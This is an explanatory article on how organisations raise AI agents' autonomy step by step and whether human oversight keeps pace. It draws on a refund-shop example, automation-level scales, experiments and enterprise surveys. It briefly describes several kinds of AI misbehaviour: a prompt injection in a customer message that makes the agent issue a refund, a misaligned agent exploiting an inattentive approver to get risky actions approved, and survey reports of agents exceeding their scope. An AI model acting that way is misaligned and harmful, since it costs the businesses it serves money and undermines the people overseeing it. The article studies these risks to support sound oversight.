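# Whether human oversight keeps pace as organizations give AI agents more autonomy step by step

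## What changes when a company lets an AI agent act instead of draft?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing records. Many companies that now use agents started with a language model that drafted text or code, which an employee then read, corrected and used. They have since let the software do more of the work, usually by removing one human check at a time. Staged escalation means raising an agent's autonomy in steps that each remove or loosen a check. It appeals to companies because each step is small and they can review how the last one went before taking the next. It is harder to tell whether human oversight keeps pace. With each step, people may learn how far they can trust the agent, or they may get used to delegating without checking.

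When a company lets an AI agent act instead of draft, the model rather than a person controls the next step of the work. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots as agents, because their language models answer questions without directing a workflow. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes an agent as working in a loop, in which it makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result, changes the plan if necessary and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The boundary is blurry, and *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being agentic as a matter of degree. By its definition, a system is more agentic the better it achieves complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. What an agent can do depends on its tools as much as on its model, since even the most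 capable model can read a refund request but cannot pay the refund without access to a payment system.

### A refund assistant in four steps

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week. At first, a language model only drafts replies. An employee reads the customer's message, opens the order record, decides whether the shop owes the money, edits the draft, sends it and makes the payment in a separate system. She sees the whole case, and a bad draft does no harm until she sends it. Even at this stage, though, the draft contains a decision ("we are happy to refund you in full"), and on a busy day she may accept it without opening the order record. This is called automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself.

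Next the shop connects the system to its order database and its payment system, which makes it an agent, and has it propose refunds. Before each payment the employee gets a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one proposed action before the agent carries it out. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, documents one way to build this. The workflow pauses and issues a token, an approval application shows the decision to the reviewer, and the application returns her yes or no so that the work can go on or fail. She is now a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each action. (The phrase often covers more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and in the last of these it includes people who merely label data.)

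No money leaves the shop until the reviewer clicks to approve it, so in principle she can stop every mistake. But she now sees the agent's summary instead of the full case, with an amount, a reason and two buttons. If the summary omits that the same customer claimed for the same parcel last month, she has to find that out herself, and nothing on the screen prompts her to look. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues asked how a reviewer would get enough context to understand what she was approving. They also warned that a person with many approvals to make has less thought to give to each, until her approval becomes a "rubber stamp".

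Automation complacency means checking a reliable automated system too little to catch its failures. It overlaps with automation bias, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, aimed to explain the two together after researchers had long studied them mostly separately. Roughly, the refund reviewer is complacent if she barely looks at the proposal, and shows automation bias if she looks at it and treats it as decisive.

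After some months without problems, the shop turns on auto-approve for refunds under $50, so the agent pays them without asking a person about each one. Commercial agents come with such settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can by default read files without asking but needs approval before it changes anything, and users can grant it lasting permission for routine tasks, according to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. The $50 limit is a crude version of OpenAI's recommendation to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change records, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

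For small refunds, the employee is now a human on the loop, meaning she watches and can intervene, but the agent does not wait for her. She has a running list of refunds and a daily total, but before she looks at either, the agent can misread the returns policy and refund every sale item for an afternoon. A fraudster can also discover that $49 claims are paid without review and file forty of them, for $1,960. A customer's message can contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants in material the agent will process so that the agent treats it as an instruction. If that text orders a $45 refund, the agent can issue it without a person's approval.

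Finally the shop lets the agent pay all refunds, and every Friday the employee compares 50 of the week's payments with the order records. She sees one payment in twenty, up to a week late. She may check more carefully than she did when she clicked to approve refunds, but the money has already gone. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user, living outside Japan, who asks a shopping agent for supplies to make a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get the money back. They advise that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. The shop has done the opposite, since its largest payments can now be reviewed only after they are made. It could partly fix this by holding big refunds for a few days or capping what the agent can pay out in a day.

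Suppose nobody does the audit in a busy week. Nothing bad surfaces, so the next month two audits are missed. Normalization of deviance happens when a group comes to accept departures from its own safety rules because nothing bad has followed. The term comes from Diane Vaughan, and Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, notes that people have partly blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on failures of this kind. Staged escalation is not deviance in itself, because a company that decides to replace approvals with an audit has changed its rule openly. Skipping that audit breaks the rule. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart when managers rewrite a rule to match what tired staff already do.

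### How to measure whether oversight keeps pace

Three quantities describe how much a human check achieves: the share of actions a person reviews, the catch rate on those (the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the reviewer stops or flags), and whether she can stop or undo the action in time. If wrong actions are no rarer among those she reviews than among the rest, the share of errors that the check stops or repairs is simply the product:

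share reviewed × catch rate × share of caught errors still stoppable or reversible

All the figures below are invented. The example assumes that the agent pays a refund the shop does not owe in 2% of cases, or 20 a week. The third row also assumes that four in five requests are for less than $50 and that the employee catches no errors when glancing at the running list.

| Arrangement | Reviewed | Catch rate | In time | Errors stopped or repaired | Out of 20 |
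|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every refund, reads each case | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 18 |
| Approves every refund, mostly from habit | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% | 8 |
| Approves only refunds of $50 or more | 20% | 90% | 100% | 18% | 3.6 |
| Audits 50 payments each Friday | 5% | 90% | 50% | 2.25% | 0.45 |

The shop's procedures describe the first two rows in identical words, and in both cases the log holds 1,000 decisions under the employee's name. Yet the check loses more than half its effect between the first row and the second. A company can easily count reviews, but it cannot calculate the catch rate from its records, because a wrong refund that the employee approved looks the same there as a correct one.

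The product counts errors, but a company may care more about money. If refunds of $50 or more make up 70% of the money wrongly paid, reviewing only those still protects 63% of it (0.7 × 0.9) with a fifth of the work. An audit can also expose a pattern, such as the misread returns policy, and so prevent next week's errors even if it recovers none of last week's losses. The last column doesn't include this benefit.

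Oversight can keep pace even when people catch a smaller share of the agent's errors. The number of errors that reach the shop's accounts is the number the agent makes times the share that slips past. If the agent makes 20 errors a week and the employee carefully checks everything before approving it, 2 slip past. If the agent improves until it makes only 2 errors a week, and the employee now checks only the larger refunds, about 1.6 slip past. The shop is slightly better off, even though it has given up most of its checking. A reasonable test is whether the harm that gets past people stays flat or shrinks as the agent gains freedom. To apply it, the shop has to know both the agent's true error rate and the share of errors its employee catches.

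John Lee and Katrina See, engineers at the University of Iowa, gave the standard account of trust in automation in 2004. *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do; Lee and See call an excess overtrust and a shortfall distrust. For the refund shop, calibrated trust means in practice that reliance matches how reliable the system is on the particular task. Lee and See also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether a person distinguishes between a system's functions. That distinction matters here because 5,000 sound refunds of $20 are good evidence of how the agent handles $20 refunds, but rather weak evidence of how it would handle a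 dispute over a $900 laptop.

### Three answers

OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It also recommends that companies start small, test with real users and extend the agent's abilities over time. Under this approach, human intervention matters most early on, when it reveals failures and unusual cases that the company can then test for. Once the company has learned enough from these checks, it has good reason to remove some of them.

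The argument depends on the checks working while they are in place. The employee who approves from habit stops 8 wrong refunds out of 20, so the shop records an error rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 2%. Poor reviewing lets errors through and also improves the agent's apparent record, which the shop will consult when it considers the next step. Some missed errors would surface later in other ways, but customers seldom report refunds they were not owed.

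Mitchell and colleagues, two of them at the AI company Hugging Face and one at the research institute Data & Society, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator loses practice and awareness, and so is least prepared when the machine fails. An agent's user also has conflicting aims, because she wants the task finished but is responsible for interrupting it. Mitchell and colleagues see a possible feedback loop as well, in which developers use the reactions of inattentive overseers to train later models. They would keep human overseers, but want developers to build in deliberate pauses and better displays, and employers to rotate reviewers and maintain their skills.

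Johann Rehberger, whose essay Willison quotes, makes a similar argument about organizations. He says vendors and their customers let unreliable output trigger consequential actions, and when this usually goes well, they drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

Others think approving single actions was the wrong form of oversight from the start. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises against requiring people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. One alternative it offers is for the user to approve a whole plan before the agent starts. Anthropic also partly shares OpenAI's view, since it interprets users' growing willingness to let its agent run as trust that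 builds with experience. The Next Web's news report *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Amazon's security leadership also rejects the human in the loop as the gold standard, and attributes the failure to reviewers' wandering attention. The Military Times opinion piece *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) calls a person whose sole function is to approve a machine's actions "not a safeguard but a design failure".

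Anthropic and Amazon have a commercial reason to favour this answer, because they sell agents or the services that run them, and approval prompts slow those products down. The answer could still be right, but a person can intervene only if she notices a problem in time, and an agent can issue a refund in seconds. Shavit and colleagues thought that some decisions, such as a large irreversible payment, may be too important to hand over if there is even a small chance of error, and they still required approval for those.

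The refund reviewer's catch rate would help settle the factual part of this disagreement. If escalation builds justified trust, her catch rate should not fall while the shop relies on her approvals, and the shop should restore checks after a bad week as readily as it removed them after good ones. If escalation gradually weakens checks, her catch rate should start high and fall while the agent's error rate stays the same. If approving single actions never worked, she should miss a large share of the wrong refunds even in her first week, before habit forms.

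## What do scales of automation say about moving up a level?

A level of automation is a position on a scale that shows which parts of a task the machine does and which the human does. Engineers have drawn up such scales since the 1970s, first for underwater robots and later for aircraft and cars, and versions now exist for AI agents. A company can use one to describe the step it is about to take. Specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have argued for years about whether a scale also helps predict what will happen to the reviewer's catch rate.

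### Ten levels, then four functions

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. They thought a fully autonomous robot was beyond the technology of the day, so they set out the ways a person and a computer could share the work. Later researchers mostly use a shortened version of their table, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The right-hand column below applies it to the refund shop.

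| Level | What the computer does | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The employee handles the request alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | It shows full refund, part refund, exchange and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the two likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one | It drafts a reply that grants the refund |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It pays after she accepts a permission prompt |
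| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It pays after a day unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | It pays and adds the payment to her running list |
| 8 | Acts, and tells her only if she asks | It pays, and she can look up the records |
| 9 | Acts, and tells her only if it decides to | It pays and reports the cases it finds unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her | It pays without reporting, and she has no way to object |

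The shop started at level 4, moved to level 5 when it introduced permission prompts, then skipped level 6 and went to level 7 for refunds under $50. With the Friday audits, it reached about level 8, because the payment records are there if the employee looks.

If the reviewer doesn't read a proposed refund, it stays unpaid at level 5 but goes through at level 6. Her inattention therefore slows the shop down at level 5, and customers complain. They don't complain at level 6 because they receive their refunds. From level 7 upwards she can no longer stop a payment, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards.

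A single number also doesn't show which part of the work has become more automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions and rated each separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In a hospital, for example, automation can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver a drug through an infusion pump. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

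By this model, the shop's move from drafting to proposing refunds was much bigger than the single step from 4 to 5 suggests. The employee used to open the order record, compare it with the customer's story and make the payment. The agent now does all of that and recommends a decision, leaving her only the final choice.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. The Institute for the Future, a forecasting group, describes this duty as "the occasional full human takeover". The handover is a problem because the driver gets control back at a difficult moment, after a stretch in which she had no reason to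 follow the traffic. A refund agent that hands a disputed case to an employee causes a milder version of this problem, since the payment can wait while the employee reads the file. If an agent gets stuck halfway through changing a live database, the employee may not have time to review what it has done before she has to act.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role that remains for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To illustrate the levels, they imagine one agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. It also gets the same request, which is to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

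At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes her lines of code. It may propose an action but can carry it out only after she approves. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, for example. She can change anything the agent contributes and take over its tasks at any time, for instance if it starts citing papers that do not exist.

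At level 3, the user acts as a consultant and loses some control. The agent plans and works for long stretches, and the user provides preferences and expert knowledge when prompted. She can pause the agent, comment on its document and have it redo a step, but she may be unable to edit the output or take over the work herself.

The level 4 user is an approver, who specifies at the start which actions need her consent. The agent shows her its plan without asking for comments, then consults her only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches one of those actions. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 3 agent might ask the user what she wants from the final report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it.

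At level 5 the user is an observer who can read an activity log and use an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see possible uses in sealed test environments and for material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

Feng and colleagues argue mainly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, and can let a limited one with access only to a calculator run all day unsupervised. If this is right, a company that upgrades to a better model can remove a check, or keep it and have fewer errors. The separation isn't complete, since few companies would leave an error-prone agent to work alone, and Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy.

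The test they propose again fails to distinguish agents that have a built-in check from agents that need one. The test would support certificates that state an agent's maximum level. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level. An agent built to wait for approval would fail the first round because nobody is there to approve anything. An agent that is free to act but makes too many mistakes would also fail that round, and the evaluator might place both at level 4.

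### Where the refund assistant sits

The shop's four steps land in rather different places on the older and the newer scale.

| Step | Ten levels (1978) | Five user roles (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies | 4 | 1, operator |
| Proposes every refund | 5 | 4, approver |
| Pays refunds under $50, asks about the rest | 7 and 5 | 4, approver |
| Pays everything, with a Friday audit | 8 | 5, observer |

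When the shop connects the system to its payment tools and adds permission prompts, the system moves up one level on the 1978 scale, to the middle. On the newer scale it moves from the lowest level to the second highest, level 4, because the employee no longer does the work and only approves it. The refund agent prepares an answer and asks her to confirm it, which is how Feng and colleagues describe level 4. A lower placement is defensible, since they also count an agent that must consult its user before each action as having little autonomy.

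The scales disagree in the opposite way about the $50 rule. The rule takes four-fifths of the decisions away from the employee, which is a move from 5 to 7 on the 1978 scale. On the newer scale she is an approver before and after, because an approver signs off only on actions that someone has marked as needing her consent. A manager who reported only the level on the newer scale would report no change for the month when most of the checking stopped.

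The newer scale also fits the refund shop awkwardly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In the shop, that is arguably the customer, who has no control over the agent, while the employee reviews work she didn't request. The scale suits a coding or research assistant better than an agent that handles a company's incoming requests.

Neither scale measures the reviewer's attention. The employee works at level 5 of the older scale whether she reads each case or approves from habit. Feng and colleagues treat rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4 of their scale. They also ask how a misaligned agent (one whose objective conflicts with its user's) might exploit the user's disengagement to get riskier actions approved. They observe that an agent that can generate revenue after one simple approval poses similar risks to an agent that does so alone.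 On that reasoning, a company that moves from level 4 to level 5 of their scale may give up very little, because the approvals had already stopped protecting it.

The levels also don't account for how many actions an agent takes or whether they can be undone. A shop with ten refund requests a week and one with 10,000 can both operate at level 5, but one employee can read every file only in the first shop. An agent that adds internal notes without asking and one that pays out money without asking are both at level 7, but the shop can delete a note and may not be able to recover the money. The same agent can also operate at several levels at once, so an average level would mean little. The refund agent reads order records without approval, refunds a $20 mug and then tells the employee, and waits for her decision on a $900 laptop.

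### What more automation did in experiments

A scale could omit all this and still be useful if moving up it had predictable effects on people. Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for such effects in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as higher if the machine did more within one of the four functions, or if it took on a later function, such as choosing as well as analysing. Because the experiments measured different things, they ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Here, a tau of 1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

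| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work. People also tended to find the work lighter, although this result varied a good deal between experiments. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse. They also tended to have less situation awareness, which is knowledge of what the system and its surroundings are doing. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther.

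The loss was most consistent when automation went from helping people gather and analyse information to also helping them choose the action. In six experiments that compared these two levels, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, and so cope better when they have to take over. They also questioned the common advice to settle for a medium level of automation, because they found no level up to which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

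The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. At least two of the six experiments have no result for performance after a breakdown, so the figure is based on four at most. Tau also uses only rankings, so it measures how consistently performance fell as automation rose, but not how far it fell.

If the boundary is real, the refund shop crossed it before its system could pay anybody, because even the drafts contained a decision. To avoid crossing it, the shop would have had the system show the order record, the customer's earlier claims and the relevant clause of the returns policy, without suggesting an answer. These experiments suggest that part of the damage to a reviewer's alertness comes when software starts to recommend, before it gains the power to act, which companies tend to treat as the big step. The power to act then adds a different problem, because mistakes take effect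 sooner and are harder to reverse.

But the experiments match AI agents only loosely. The breakdown results concern automation that stops and leaves a person to do the job by hand. A refund agent is more likely to carry on and pay the wrong amount, with a plausible reason attached. The more relevant result for the refund reviewer is the one for situation awareness, where the meta-analysis counted failures to notice wrong advice. The average there was −0.29, much less alarming than −0.90, and two of the eleven experiments found the opposite effect.

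### The dispute over levels

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the trade-off holds for professionals in complex jobs. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, and found no common pattern across the five. Airline pilots did better with more automation, while military personnel planning drone routes did worse, even when the automation worked. Among the nuclear operators, more automation made no difference to performance or workload but was associated with better situation awareness, the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

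Jamieson and Skraaning repeated their challenge in 2019. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the two had found no effect from the degree of automation (DOA) but had not properly tested the trade-off. The same complaint applies to the five experiments. Only one, with air traffic controllers, has a result for performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect. The five therefore give good reason to doubt that more automation reliably helps experts with routine work, but very little evidence about how experts cope when it fails, which is the half of the trade-off that matters for oversight.

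Supporters of levels disagree about how to improve them. The engineer David Kaber, whose critical article Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, wants researchers to describe in detail how people respond at each level. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, gives the SAE driving scale as an example of a scale that needs finer description. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the existing model and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning expect little from either approach. They argue that if a concept has predicted poorly for decades, the concept itself may be at fault, and adding detail will not fix it.

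Johnson and colleagues object to the very idea of levels. Sheridan and Verplank's original title limited their table to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole jobs, and Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A machine's level also depends on how its task is defined. The driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were built to be fully autonomous on a set course, but they might have been far from autonomous at fetching groceries.

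Johnson and colleagues doubt even the order of the levels. A machine that lists options may hold more power than the person who picks one, if it filters the list and the person has no other way to learn what the options are, even though listing options seems to involve less autonomy than selecting one. The refund agent is in that position whenever it decides which facts go into its summary. Johnson and colleagues would ask what the person and the machine each need from the other at every stage, rather than how independent the machine is. To approve an action, for example, a person needs to know the machine's reasons and how confident it is. The refund shop's permission prompt gives her only part of this, and that would not lower its rating on either scale.

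Some airlines have already abandoned levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that wrote explicit levels into their policies for pilots. After trying the levels in training and in flight, several airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off separately. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation. A company could write its rules for an agent the same way, recording for each kind of action who gathers the evidence, who decides, how long a person has to stop it and whether anyone can undo it. Under such rules, the $50 exemption would appear as a change to four-fifths of the shop's refunds, even though the employee was still called the approver.

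## How far have companies gone in letting agents act alone?

Most large companies that use AI agents now let some of them work without a person watching, but far fewer let agents start payments or sign contracts. The number of companies at each stage is harder to estimate because the studies with the most careful methods are small and date from 2025, while most of the large 2026 surveys come from businesses that sell AI products or advice. Accounts of single companies show more clearly which checks people drop first and which they keep, though few of these accounts are independent.

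### Agents in use in 2025

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and ran an online survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They analysed the 86 of 306 valid responses that concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Only 60 respondents answered the question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these, 68% said at most ten, including 47% who said fewer than five.

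The refund agent needs only about three steps to read an order, check the returns policy and pay, so a ten-step limit is looser than it may sound. The interviews are more informative about what agents can do in those steps, which matters more than the number of steps. Sixteen of the 20 teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance and give the agent freedom only within each task. One agent helps engineers investigate software failures, but it can only read the live system and file a bug report. Another recommends actions, which engineers carry out. The one agent that is free to explore works in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and its changes have to pass automated tests.

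Of 31 respondents asked how they evaluate their agents, 74% said that people judge the output, and 52% said that a language model does, often alongside people. Pan and colleagues call the first method human-in-the-loop evaluation. It includes both experts who help write tests before launch and engineers who approve a live agent's actions, so the 74% is not the share of agents that wait for human approval.

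About half of the systems serve a company's own employees. Interviewees said they release agents to colleagues first because errors do less harm inside the company and people are available to oversee the work. This is also staged escalation, but it widens the audience and may leave the agent's permissions unchanged. The survey recruited respondents through AI events, an online course and professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

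*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at products, using public documentation as of the end of 2025 to place 30 prominent agents on the scale of five user roles that Feng had helped devise. Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, because they act and then wait for the user's next message. The five browser agents, which click through websites on the user's behalf, reach levels 4 and 5. Two of them give the user no easy way to intervene before they finish.

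Agents that businesses build on platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio often move to a higher level of autonomy when they go live. An employee designs the agent at level 1 or 2, choosing its triggers and actions. A new email or a changed record can then start the agent, which often works at levels 3 to 5 with nobody taking part. For example, HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it. An employee who sets up such a trigger gives up many future approvals in one decision.

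The products also differed in which actions they asked users to approve. Three coding agents needed confirmation before they edited files or ran commands, whereas four browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four that could act autonomously had none. Staufer and colleagues recorded what the products allow, so their index doesn't show how strictly customers configure them. It also leaves out simple assistants, because it covers only products with substantial autonomy.

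### What managers report

The figures for 2026 come mostly from surveys of managers. The accounting and consulting firm EY ran one with the research company Oxford Economics, and EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) gives its results along with those of a smaller EY poll in the US. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey that the market researcher Vanson Bourne carried out with the consulting firm Avanade. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) covers a survey that the software company SAS commissioned. Zapier, which sells automation software, reports a poll in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026). *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a figure from Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems.

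| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY and Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Agents can make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| | | Agents can start financial transactions | 21% |
| | | Agents can sign and execute contracts | 19% |
| EY, US poll | The 91% of 202 AI executives at large listed companies who use agents | Some systems work without real-time human involvement | 85% |
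| Vanson Bourne and Avanade | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Chatbots and virtual agents act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval | 59% |
| SAS | 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries | Agents play some part in decisions | Nearly 90% |
| Zapier | Executives | People oversee only high-stakes work, or nothing | 45% |
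| Dynatrace | Large enterprises | Share of agents' decisions that a human verifies | 69% |

These results are hard to compare because the shares in the table could describe largely the same companies. After the refund shop began auto-approving refunds under $50, for example, its manager would have answered yes to Avanade, SAS and Zapier, and to EY's US poll. She would have told Dynatrace that a person verifies 20% of the agent's decisions. Whether she belonged to EY's 41% would depend on whether she considered a $49 refund material. Zapier's 45% also combines executives who check important work carefully with executives who check nothing.

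Managers may also not know what their companies allow. In the Avanade survey, 54% said that standalone tools for writing text or code could work without routine review or approval, and 56% said the same of robotic process automation, software that follows a fixed script. These technologies carry very different risks, so the similar figures suggest that many managers gave a general impression rather than looking up a rule. Pogorelec also cautions that the figures reflect what managers believe their teams are running.

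EY's questions about errors have a similar weakness. In the previous 12 months, 99% of organizations had at least one problem or near miss with an agent that required intervention, but EY did not ask how serious these were. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another survey, in which about two-thirds of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended scope. Most organizations in EY's survey that had seen an agent take a wrong action said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, but they could count only the wrong actions that somebody noticed.

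Only 6% of the organizations, or about 105, had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. These organizations were more willing than the rest to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54% against 33%). Companies may build controls first and then remove approvals, or those that already wanted to give agents more freedom may have bought more controls for that reason. EconoTimes points out that the survey shows only associations. EY sells risk and technology consulting, so it benefits if executives worry about a shortage of controls. EY (2026) announced its US poll with the headline that "autonomous AI implementation outpaces oversight".

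Some industries appear much more cautious. In PYMNTS's July survey, reported in *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms let agents look things up but not carry out actions. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June, and IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks down the results by type of work. Twelve per cent were scaling up agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, but only 3% in manufacturing. In knowledge management, agents can often be useful by finding and summarising documents, without permission to change anything.

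The polls of large companies are also a poor guide to the average business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those asked. About 18% used AI, and 66% of those users said it only helped with tasks and neither replaced existing ones nor created new ones. The low response rate can bias the results, but the Census Bureau drew its sample from businesses of all sizes and had no product to promote.

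Surveys from different years do not reliably show how quickly companies have given agents more autonomy. In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders, with sponsorship from AWS and Workato, which sells automation software. Fortune (2025) reports that 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or noncore processes. Later that year, Dev Rishi, a manager at the security company Rubrik, spent four months meeting executives from 180 companies. Gerut (2025) reports in *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* that about half were still building prototypes and none had reached what Rishi called autonomous AI. EY's figure of 41% for late 2026 is not directly comparable with these results, because EY asked different people a different question. When VentureBeat repeated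 a question, the share of companies that allowed or planned unreviewed changes to live software fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*.

### Three companies that stopped approving each command

In 2025 Claude Code still asked its user by default before changing anything, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the default. In auto mode, an automated reviewer (a model or program) checks each action in place of a person and blocks those that look harmful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health, reports that across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions. Anthropic had every reason to choose satisfied customers, so the article is better evidence of how these companies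 work than of how good their results are.

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, adopted Claude Code in late 2025. Its engineers hated approving every command, but the company thought it too dangerous to skip permission checks altogether. Kai Zhou, a Nuro software engineer, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He shelved it when auto mode came out. He now uses auto mode for all his coding, often with three or four sessions running at once. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before accepting. For this kind of work, human review now happens when the proposal is finished rather than at each command. Vorwerck doesn't mention how closely anyone read the three proposals.

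Zhou goes back to approving actions himself when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him, and he reads each review before it goes out. Engineers at Nuro also block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it, so the automated reviewer never has to assess them.

Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, removed repeated prompts, such as requests for folder access. Martin Emde, who works on its AI tools, has started 2,425 sessions since December 2025, mostly in auto mode. Some jobs, such as compiling daily notes from several work applications, run unattended. His team found that the automated reviewer had blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as a sign that the reviewer is useful, but it doesn't show what share of harmful actions the reviewer catches.

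Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, still checks each action himself when the agent works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. He weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could make and "how catastrophic that would be". For his other work, he had wanted the speed of a setting that bypasses all permission prompts, without the danger. Auto mode is looser than approving every action but stricter than bypassing all prompts, so it adds a check for an engineer who would otherwise have bypassed them.

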